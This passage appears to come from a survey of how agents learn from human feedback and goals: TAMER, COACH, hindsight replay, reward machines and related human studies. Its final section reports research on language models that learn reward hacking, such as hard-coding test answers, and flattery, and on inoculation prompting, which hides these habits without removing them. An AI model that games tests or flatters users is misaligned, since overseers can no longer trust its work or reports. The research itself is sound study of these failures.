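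$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h$ is the history of states, actions and feedback so far. The prior $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability the learner assigned to a policy before receiving any feedback. Each factor in the product is the probability that the teacher would have given feedback $f_i$ for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ if $\pi^*$ were the target. The sign $\propto$ means the learner scales the results so they add up to 1. A policy becomes more probable if the teacher's actual feedback would have been likely with that policy as the target.

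Feedback ranges from $-1$ to 1, and Ho and colleagues set its likelihood after correct and incorrect actions to

$$P(f \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta f}}, \qquad P(f \mid \text{incorrect}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta f}}$$

The number $\beta$ (beta) sets how consistent the learner expects the teacher to be. At $\beta = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the strongest praise is about 7.4 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. Silence counts as feedback of 0, which is equally likely after both, so the learner gets no information from it.

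Suppose a teacher praises every step to the right in the corridor, and the learner starts by assigning every policy equal probability. One unit of praise for going right in cell 4 raises the probability that right is correct there from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. Once the teacher has praised a step right in every cell, the learner walks straight to the end.

A reward maximizer given the same praise does better by pacing near the end than by finishing if its discount factor is above about 0.62. This is the same positive reward cycle that the bonus for steps to the right creates. Punishing steps to the left removes the cycle in the corridor, but it may not be enough on a grid, where a loop can contain more correct steps than incorrect ones.

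### How people train virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues built such a grid with nine tiles in a square, a dog at the bottom left, a house at the top right and a garden covering the four tiles at the bottom right. The dog should go up, up, right and right, which takes it around the garden. But after three correct steps it could also move down into the garden, move down again and then leave to the left, which brings it back to the start. Leaving the garden is correct, so a teacher who comments on each action praises four steps of this loop and scolds two.

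In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take a single step, covering every possible move. After each step, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. Thirty-six people produced at least one positive reward cycle. This count relied partly on people's judgements of what dogs like. For example, 35 people said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. Going round the six-step loop would have earned 1.20 on average, on a scale where the treats counted as 1.

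People may think of shocks and biscuits as incentives but of scolding and praise as speech, so mixing them on one scale may have skewed the result. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 one with only verbal feedback. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

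A good teacher might also reduce the praise as the dog improves, but a test with isolated steps can't show this. In two further experiments, people trained a single dog that they believed was responding to them but that actually improved on a fixed schedule. They did reduce their rewards, but after two days of perfect behaviour the loop still earned 0.67 on average. After seven days it earned 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero, though people were still rewarding the steps along the path. Some of them were evidently phasing out the rewards, but slowly enough that a reward maximizer would have had days to find the loop.

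In the most direct test, people taught real learning programs. In Experiment 3a, 180 people each trained one of six kinds of virtual dog for ten game days. Each day ended when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps. Four kinds maximized reward. Two were Q-learners with eligibility traces, and two were planners that knew the map. In each pair, one started with optimistic values and the other with zeros. The other two kinds were action-signalling learners with different priors.

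People taught all six kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling dogs learned to go on into the house. The reward maximizers tended to walk around on the path collecting praise. Their trainers did not reduce the rewards these dogs were exploiting any more than the other trainers did, and the planners received slightly larger ones.

The reward maximizers could have been taught in ten days. Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house, mild punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards along the path, and nothing else. It succeeded with all six kinds. Two repeats of the experiment, each with 180 people, had the same main result. In one, the dogs never acted at random. In the other, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

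The planners were harder to teach than the Q-learners, although they knew the map and could work out how to reach any tile. They used this knowledge to find the loops that gave the most reward, whereas a Q-learner sometimes settled for the first rewarding route it found, which was the one its teacher wanted. Optimistic starting values also made the dogs harder to teach, although such values help an agent find a hidden reward. Untrained teachers therefore have more trouble teaching agents that are better at maximizing reward, much as improving an agent can make a shaping reward stop working.

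But not everyone commented on actions. When Ho and colleagues grouped the people in the first experiment by their feedback, 15 had praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, 16 had rated the place where the dog ended up, and eight fitted neither pattern. People who rated places rewarded a dog for stepping onto the path even if it was walking away from the house. Most of them knew the goal, since only five had failed to mention the house when asked what the dog should learn. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues), an earlier report of the same experiment, used a different measure of similarity and found 17 people in each of the two large groups. Only one person's feedback looked designed for a learner that maximizes reward.

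The evidence that people don't teach as if the learner maximized reward is therefore stronger than the evidence that they label actions as correct or incorrect. People who rated places may have been teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path", or may have assumed that the dog could already tell path from garden. The participants were also online workers teaching simulated pupils, and a professional dog trainer might do better.

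### What a message requires

An ant or a table of Q-values cannot represent a teacher who wants something, so people's natural way of teaching works poorly on the simplest agents. The same limitation may help explain why other animals seldom teach with rewards and punishments. According to *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), theorists expected animals to reward and punish one another often, but biologists found surprisingly few cases. A bitten animal may be unable to tell which of its actions caused the bite.

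It is less clear how real dogs and children learn from feedback. The 2019 paper suggests that they may well treat it as communication, because people manage to teach them. Dogs, unlike wolves, also respond to eye contact and other signs that someone is addressing them. But a real dog may want to go into the house anyway, or may discount future biscuits so steeply that the loop doesn't appeal to it. Either would lead an ordinary reward maximizer to finish the task.

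### Building the teacher into the learning rule

For an agent that can't represent a teacher, the designer has to put the assumption about the teacher into the learning rule. The Bayesian formula looks too complicated for a table, but it simplifies greatly when the learner starts with all policies equally probable. Let $S(s,a)$ be the sum of all the feedback that the agent has received for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Every factor that doesn't depend on the choice of $a$ cancels, which leaves

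$$P(\pi^*(s) = a \mid h) \propto e^{\beta S(s,a)}$$

The learner should therefore choose the action with the highest total. One of the two action-signalling dogs in Ho and colleagues' study started from this prior, with all 2,592 possible policies equally probable, so a table of running totals would have made the same choices as that dog. The table has as many entries as a Q-table, and nothing in it represents a person. The designer accounts for the teacher only by deciding to add up feedback and ignore what happens next.

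This works only for teachers who behave as the rule assumes. If a teacher who rates places praises steps forwards and backwards along the path equally, both directions get the same total, and the agent learns to avoid the garden but not which way to walk.

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had earlier built a similar assumption into a learner. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats feedback as a judgement to predict. In a table, its update would be

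$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left[f - H(s,a)\right]$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the feedback that the trainer would give. The agent then chooses the action with the highest estimate. This is Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. Looking no further ahead than the next reward would normally be a serious handicap, but the trainer has presumably thought about the consequences already, so the agent doesn't need to. A learner that doesn't look ahead also can't find a positive reward cycle.

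The original program used a weighted sum of features of the situation instead of a table, so that feedback in one situation would affect similar ones. With human trainers, it learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines per game of Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned alone. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone explain that speed matters in tasks like driving because the agent can't be allowed to fail many times.

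TAMER can forget a behavior it has learned because it treats each piece of feedback as a new measurement of the same quantity. Suppose an agent's estimate is 4 for staying still and 2 for moving forward, and the trainer then gives a reward of only 1 each time it stays still. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first reward lowers the estimate for staying to 2.5 and the second lowers it to 1.75. The agent then moves forward, although the trainer has only rewarded it for staying. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports that this happened with a real robot after a single small reward. If the agent had kept running totals instead, the extra rewards would have raised its estimate for staying.

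### Feedback that depends on the learner

A teacher may praise an action less because it is no longer an achievement. In a 2017 paper on policy-dependent feedback, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this by having people train a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing a green area. In the first two episodes, the dog walked straight through the green area, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the detour. On average, people praised the first step of the detour only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior. On a scale from $-50$ to 50, they gave it an average of 9.8 if the dog had walked through the green area before, $-18.3$ if it had already been taking the detour and $-10.8$ if it had been taking the best route.

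The researchers conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's present policy:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Suppose going right in some cell is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0.8. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss has a value of 0.85 there, so going right has an advantage of 0.05. Once the agent always goes right, that advantage is 0. Praise that follows the advantage therefore fades as the agent learns. The advantage can also change sign, so a teacher who follows it would praise a mediocre action while the agent usually does worse, then criticize the same action once the agent usually does better.

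The match isn't exact. For a dog that always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of 0, but people gave that dog the lowest average of the three groups. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that never improved.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm in the same paper, uses feedback $f$ to change the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

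Here $\theta$ (theta) stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi$ is the direction of change in those numbers that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback moves $\theta$ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability compensates for the agent getting more feedback on actions it takes more often.

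For the corridor, let each cell have one number $\theta$, and let the probability of going right be $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The fraction in the update is $1-p$ after a step right. With $\theta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, feedback of 1 for a step right raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.62, and the same feedback for a second step right from that cell raises it to 0.71. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so the agent keeps a habit after the teacher stops praising it. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH improves the agent's expected return until the policy reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

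MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the program applied feedback to the robot's action 0.2 seconds earlier and used eligibility traces to credit actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. In one, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave a large reward on arrival that strengthened the whole approach. After that, it went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew both algorithms and used strategies that suit COACH, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how either algorithm would perform with ordinary users.

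*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy if the trainer gives ordinary rewards instead of advantages. COACH ignores the discount factor, so it behaves as if future rewards counted in full. In the paper's example, going left brings a reward of 4 and then one of 10, while going right brings 10 at once. Left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. At $\gamma = 0.5$, left is worth only 9, but COACH still learns to go left.

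Their correction, E-COACH, multiplies each update at step $t$ of an episode by $\gamma^t$ and gives every earlier action in the episode full credit for the latest feedback. They prove that it converges, though possibly only to a local optimum, for three kinds of feedback: ordinary rewards, advantages, and a 1 for each correct action and 0 for each incorrect one.

The proof for the 1-or-0 feedback assumes that an agent which always acts correctly collects praise forever, for a total of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, but in the corridor the praise stops at the goal. E-COACH passes later praise back to earlier actions, so it maximizes total praise and can fall into the same cycle as a Q-learner. The designer could prevent this by adding all the praise that would have followed, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, to the last step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing would then earn 10, about twice as much as pacing.

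TAMER, running totals and COACH without traces have the opposite weakness. They learn the corridor easily if the teacher praises each correct step, but they learn only the last step if the teacher rewards only arrival at the far end. For this reason, TAMER did poorly with ordinary rewards in Shah and colleagues' tests on a grid of 100 cells. Before choosing the rule, a designer therefore has to know or guess how the teacher will use the buttons.

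*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central lesson of this research is that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward. It suggests the lesson also applies to other signals that depend on what the learner can already do, including most exploration bonuses. It is still unclear whether treating such signals as fixed rewards makes training unstable. Some evidence points the other way, as *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that using people's live ratings directly as frequent rewards has worked better than earlier approaches on some difficult tasks with visual input.

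### Punishment as communication

People also seem to treat punishment as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys its message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations prefer it. They also expect a punishment to teach more when its purpose is easier to work out. These findings are about expectations, so they don't show that harmless punishments are as effective. Still, they are hard to explain if people think of punishment only as something unpleasant that makes an action less attractive. Similarly, in studies of revenge that Ho and colleagues cite, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why they were punished.

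A message can also tell the learner about its sender. *What people learn from punishment* argues that observers judge the punished act and the authority's motives at the same time. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes an experiment in which people rated how wrong an act was and how just, selfish or biased the authority was, before and after seeing a punishment. Their earlier beliefs affected how much they changed their minds about each. For instance, someone who already thinks an authority is biased can explain a harsh punishment without concluding that the act was wrong. Punishers may take this into account. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* describes a model in which punishers choose a punishment partly for what observers will conclude about the punisher.

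Praise can even have the opposite of its usual effect. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which learners welcomed praise and disliked criticism from a teacher who didn't know their ability. When the teacher did know it, the learners responded badly to praise and well to criticism, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expects little of them.

The formula for the action-signalling learner can't reproduce any of this, because it describes the teacher only by the number $\beta$. A designer could add the teacher's motives and beliefs to the list of things the learner infers, but the inference would then no longer simplify to a table of totals. For a very simple agent, it is probably easier to instruct the trainer to praise correct actions consistently than to make the agent able to interpret sarcasm.

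### When the teacher leaves

Taught behaviour often outlasts the teaching. *Social is special* gives the example of a student who is praised by a mentor for short, clear sentences and keeps writing them after graduation, when the mentor no longer reads the work. If the praise had been only an incentive, the student should have stopped, much as an animal stops walking a path that no longer leads to honey. According to the paper, the praise carried information about the value of clear writing, which remains true without the mentor. COACH and the running totals keep what they have learned for a simpler reason, since they don't change when there is no feedback.

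Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that learners come to produce a caregiver's rewards themselves once the caregiver is gone. Their simulated agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from its reward. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent soon stopped going to the square. This was almost inevitable, because without the caregiver's reward, the penalty for moving makes it best never to step forward.

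The improved agent has a second neural network, which learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and action. The agent then maximizes

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the reward from the environment (here only the cost of moving), $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the second network's prediction of it. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

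A designer could get the same persistence by switching off learning when the teacher leaves, but the internal reward is more useful when the agent's surroundings change. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from the internal reward did better than agents with learning switched off, and about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. This is probably because recognising the green square is easier than planning a route to it, so the prediction carried over to the new grids better than the policy did. GUIDE, the system that *Pref-GUIDE* builds on, similarly learns to predict human trainers' ratings so that training can continue without them. *Pref-GUIDE* corrects for drift in trainers' standards by comparing only ratings given within a short time of each other and learning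 which behaviour the trainer preferred.

The agent also inherits any mistakes in its prediction. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but its visits to the green square declined. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty prediction rewarded.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second character reached the square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a human caregiver would more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder, because the agent has then done its part. If the agent couldn't work out why the caregiver approved, it would learn that moving boulders is the goal.

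## Giving the agent a representation of the goal

So far the designer has had to put the whole goal into the rewards, because the agent had no other way to receive it. The alternative is to make the goal an input. A goal-conditioned agent gets a description of the goal along with the state, so its policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. Its Q-values depend on the goal too:

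$$Q_\pi(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ g\right]$$

Here the return $G_t$ counts the rewards for goal $g$. The designer needs only a test for whether a state satisfies a given goal, not a new reward function for each goal.

In the corridor, a cell number can represent the goal. A table then needs a separate set of entries for each goal, so with $N = 10$ and cells 1 to 10 as possible goals, it has 200 entries instead of 20. The agent still doesn't represent why the designer wants it in cell 4. But once it has learned to reach cells 4 and 10, the designer can send it to either one by changing one number, without retraining.

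Abel and Ho use the example of a rat to show why a goal is more flexible than a stored behaviour. The rat knows two paths to a big cheese, one that collects a small blue cheese on the way and one that collects a small pink cheese. Averaging the two paths would take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a path. A goal-conditioned table can't do this either, because it has no entries for a combined goal until it has trained on one.

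### Learning from attempts that fail

A hockey player who shoots wide of the net on the right has learned how to score if the net were further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning algorithm based on this idea. The program picks a goal and includes it in the agent's input. It records each step as a state, an action, the next state, the goal and the reward. After the episode, it copies the records, replaces the goal in the copies with one that the agent did reach, such as the episode's final state, and recalculates the rewards. It then trains the agent on a mixture of originals and copies.

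Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. Relabelling also requires a learning rule that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. Q-learning can do this because its update uses the highest action value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent took there.

Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives $-1$ per step until the row matches a target. Suppose the row starts at 0000, the target is 1111, and the agent flips the first bit, the third, the first again and the second. The row ends at 0110, and the agent has received only $-1$s. If the program relabels the episode with 0110 as the target, the last flip becomes a success, and the agent learns that flipping the second bit turns 0010 into 0110.

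A deep Q-network solved the task only up to 13 bits without hindsight, and up to 50 with it. There are 8,192 possible rows of 13 bits and more than a quadrillion of 50. Rewarding novelty would not have helped, because the agent already visited varied states and there were too many to search. The network could hardly have seen most of the 50-bit targets in training, so it presumably learned a general rule, such as flipping a bit that differs from the target.

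A table can't generalise like this. If the corridor learner sets out for cell 10 and ends up in cell 4, hindsight raises the entries for reaching cell 4 and leaves those for cell 10 at zero. The designer can still use those raised entries by sending the agent to the furthest cell it has learned to reach and letting it act at random from there. Go-Explore does the same, but restores a saved state instead of having the agent walk back. In the corridor where a step left sends the agent back to the start, getting from cell $k$ to cell $k+1$ then takes $k+2$ steps on average, including the walks back. If the program replays each episode often enough to learn the route, the agent needs about 230 steps for 20 cells and 860 for 40, compared with about two million and two trillion if it moved at random throughout.

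The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The agent earned 0 when the object was close enough to the target and $-1$ otherwise. Without hindsight, the learning algorithm solved none of these tasks, and adding a novelty bonus helped it make only some progress on sliding. With hindsight, it solved all three almost perfectly, although half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the gripper. Hindsight helped even when the target was the same in every episode, but the agent learned faster when it trained on many targets.

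Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried replacing the success signal with rewards based on distance, but the agent failed at all three tasks, with or without hindsight. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, probably because clumsy pushes in the wrong direction reduced its reward. This result isn't evidence against potential-based shaping, which adds to the original reward instead of replacing it.

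In these experiments, the designers had already defined a goal as the position of the object, so the final position of the gripper, for instance, didn't matter. Hindsight replay relies on someone choosing which features of a state make it a success.

### Training on a single goal

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) removed the success test from training as well. Its agent receives one observation of the finished task, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and tries to reach that state in every episode. It gets no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to start with.

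The agent learns by predicting its own future. One neural network turns a state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a possible future state into a list $\psi(s_f)$. The program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It trains the networks to make this score high for a state that really did come later in the same episode, and low for states drawn from elsewhere. After successful training,

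$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g) = \log Q(s,a,g) - \log \rho(g)$$

where $Q(s,a,g)$ measures how likely the agent is to be at $g$ later on, with sooner counting for more, and $\rho(g)$ measures how common $g$ is in the agent's experience overall. The second term is the same for every action, so the agent can choose actions by their scores.

The agent reached the goal in all three robot tasks, which is surprising because its predictions about the goal are worthless before it first succeeds. On average, it first put a lid on a box after 3,197 attempts, a block in a bin after 9,329 and a peg in a hole after 15,895, while a policy acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes on any of the tasks. The agent learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. It did better than both a version trained on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people and a standard algorithm with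 detailed hand-made rewards. The standard algorithm increased its reward during training but rarely reached the goal.

Liu and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that the method stopped working well when a single network took in the state, action and goal together, which suggested that the two separate lists were important. When they gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal and then got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored.

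Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. Under an assumption about how well training aligns the two lists, they prove that the agent is in effect maximising

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)$$

This is an ordinary return in which the reward for a state is its similarity to the goal, as the agent currently represents them. At the start, the untrained network gives nearly every state the same representation, so nearly every state resembles the goal. Training then makes the representations of visited states more distinct from one another. The part they share with the goal doesn't help distinguish them, so it shrinks, and the reward for those states falls. States the agent hasn't visited still resemble the goal, so it goes to them next. Once it reaches the goal, the representations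 of states along the successful path become more similar to the goal's, and the agent repeats that path.

This works much like optimistic starting values. It doesn't seem to depend on neural networks, since Bastankhah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified tabular version. So single-goal training still has a reward, but the agent computes it from its own representation and the designer no longer chooses it directly.

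Other researchers define the reward this way on purpose. *BeJEPA* (2026) rewards a simulated humanoid according to how similar the learned representation of its current state is to that of the goal. A fixed goal makes it reach a position, and a sequence of goals makes it follow a movement. The agent predicts the average representation of its future states, and comparing that prediction with the goal's representation gives the return.

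### Showing the agent which stage it has reached

A picture of the finished state can't express a task in which the order of events matters. Suppose a corridor has a key in cell 0 and a locked door in cell 10, and the agent starts in cell 5. Entering cell 10 with the key gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Entering it without the key does nothing. The agent has to go left from cell 1 to reach the key, then right from cell 1 to take the key to the door. If it perceives only its cell, it can't solve the task by always making the same move in each cell.

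Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Machines*, address tasks like this by adding a small machine that keeps track of progress. It has a list of stages, a rule for which event leads from one stage to the next, and a reward for each such change. Here there are two stages, "no key" and "key", and then the end. Picking up the key moves the machine from the first stage to the second, and reaching the door moves it from the second to the end and pays 1. The agent sees the stage as well as its cell, so its table has separate entries for each combination. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the entries for cell 5 settle at these values:

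| Situation | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 5, no key | 0.869 | 0.851 |
| Cell 5, with the key | 0.941 | 0.961 |

The agent now goes left for the key and then right for the door. The stage serves the same purpose as the stored colour in the T-shaped maze. The program that tracked Bob's lever presses kept its record hidden, whereas this one shows the agent the part it needs. To the agent, though, the stage is only another label, and nothing in the table represents a key.

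Knowing the stage doesn't shorten the agent's first search. A wandering agent needs 80 steps on average to find the key and another 110 to reach the door, so its first reward comes after 190 steps. The designer can also have the machine give a reward for finding the key, which brings the first reward forward to step 80. The machine never returns to the first stage, so the agent can't go in a cycle to collect this reward again.

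The program can also reuse experience across stages. Half the time, the agent enters cell 10 before it has found the key. It gets no reward, but the program can work out that the same step would have earned 1 in the second stage and update the second-stage entry too. The agent then learns which step to take at the door before it has ever held the key. As in hindsight replay, the program calculates the reward that a real step would have earned under different circumstances.

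Temporal logic is a language for describing goals, and reward machines often represent it. Abel and Ho class it as more expressive than rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It still works with the standard methods for computing values, but somebody has to break the task into stages and build a detector for each event.

### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways people can use language to tell an agent what they want. An instruction names an action ("take the spotted red mushroom"), while a description gives information about rewards ("green mushrooms are good").

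In their game, a listener picks one mushroom from a patch of three. A mushroom gains 2 points for being green and loses 2 for being blue, and gains 1 for spots and loses 1 for stripes. Being red or plain makes no difference. This gives nine kinds of mushroom and 84 possible patches. The speaker knows the points and can see the first patch but not the later ones. If the listener will visit $H$ patches in all, the usefulness of an utterance $u$ is

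$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the listener's expected reward in the visible patch and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over all patches.

For example, suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth $-1$ and a spotted blue one worth $-1$. Telling the listener to take the spotted red one earns 1 now, but only 0.25 on average in each later patch, because two thirds of patches don't contain that mushroom and the listener then has to guess. Saying "Green is worth 2" doesn't help now, because no visible mushroom is green and guessing earns $-0.33$ on average. But this description earns about 1.29 in each later patch if the listener always acts on it. Over two patches, including the current one, the instruction earns more in total (1.25 against 0.95). Over three,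 the description earns more (2.24 against 1.5).

Sumers and colleagues then had 99 people advise 28 imaginary tourists each. Almost all used both kinds of utterance, and they favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more. A listener that knows about this tendency can infer more than the words literally mean. One that inferred both the speaker's preferences and how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned 0.94 per future patch, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the words literally.

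*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a shorter paper from the same year, presents speaking as a form of reward design, because the speaker chooses words according to the behaviour they will produce. Its simulations also show that when the speaker is thinking only of the visible patch, a listener that assumes the advice is general does worse than one that takes the words literally.

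Both papers assume that the listener already understands the words. The corridor learner could follow an instruction like "go right in cell 4" if the designer translated it into a change to one entry. It could not use a description like "green is good", because its cells are only labels and have no features for a word to refer to.

### Whether goals are easier for people to write

Even if an agent can accept a goal as input, somebody has to state the goal correctly. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without AI expertise find this easier than writing rewards. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified the behaviour in each video in two ways, by listing facts that should be true at the end and by filling in a grid of scores for taking an action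 while a fact was true. For instance, the robot might score 50 for finishing while holding the suitcase. Another 15 people saw a finished specification and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

The researchers had expected goals to win. In the main study, people wrote correct rewards more often, so the researchers ran two follow-ups:

| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
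|---|---|---|
| Specifying, main study | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Specifying, with videos that showed facts becoming false | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Specifying, suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 93.3% | 91.1% |

The most common mistake people made when specifying goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. They listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible. They were describing a procedure, whose intermediate steps fit in a grid of scores but not in a list of facts about the final state. Rani and colleagues suggest that reward machines might be a promising way for people to specify tasks.

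Goals clearly took people less effort than rewards. People rated the workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and rewards took about 1.8 times as long. Most said goals were easier. The accuracy figures are less reliable, because the first follow-up had only five participants and the main study counted a reward function as correct even if it also allowed other behaviour. The tasks were also short and predictable, with six or seven facts each, and the loops and random outcomes that caused experts so much trouble with rewards could not occur.

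### When the agent already knows what the task is

Large language models can represent many tasks before a designer trains them for a particular one. An instruction in the training data can then change what a model learns from the same answers.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. A model trained on such examples normally learns to cheat. The researchers added an instruction to each training problem asking for code that would pass only that test, then left the instruction out when they used the model. This model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every example had been a cheat. It had apparently learned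 to write working code without learning to cheat unasked.

In another experiment, the model had to rate restaurant reviews. Every training review that mentioned the ambience had a high rating and every other review had a low one, so "ambience means good" fitted the data perfectly, much as "run to the end" fitted the training levels in CoinRun. The test reviews had the reverse pattern. Telling the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience prevented most of the loss of accuracy that the misleading pattern would otherwise have caused.

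If the instruction were part of a Q-table's state label, training with it would change only the entries for states with that label, and the agent would learn nothing about states without it. The language model, by contrast, keeps the useful skill when the instruction is absent, but shows much less of the bad habit. The meaning of the instruction matters, because unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding a particular programming language, worked much worse. Instructions that most strongly drew out the bad behaviour before training usually worked best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

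The method can be sensitive to exact wording. In an experiment on flattery, the model learned from examples to agree with a user's answers to maths problems. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues trained on example answers rather than rewards. For reinforcement learning, they propose collecting the model's answers to an ordinary prompt, then training on them as if the prompt had asked for the bad behaviour. Evidence is mixed on whether this works as well with rewards. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude models. But they cite a 2026 study that found only partial protection against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured). *Shallow Beliefs*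 (2026) uses prompts in reinforcement learning that tell the model hacking is helpful here because it reveals flaws in the training tasks. It finds that training on synthetic documents doesn't give similar protection.

Later tests also show that the bad behaviour can often still be triggered. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that inoculation moves the triggers for the behaviour outside the model's normal use. A user may still type one of them.

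Africa and Holmes measured this with three larger models. Training one of them on hard-coded solutions led it to hard-code 96% of its answers to new problems. Inoculation with some clean examples mixed in reduced this to 5%, but the rate was 76% when they typed the training instruction back in. They therefore replaced the instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. They first trained the token to stand for the bad behaviour, then removed it before anyone used the model. After this change, the model hard-coded 30% of its answers when given the English instruction, about the same as before any training. The rate was still 74% on a second model, and the method failed for flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that even where the method works, it hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

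### Rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts

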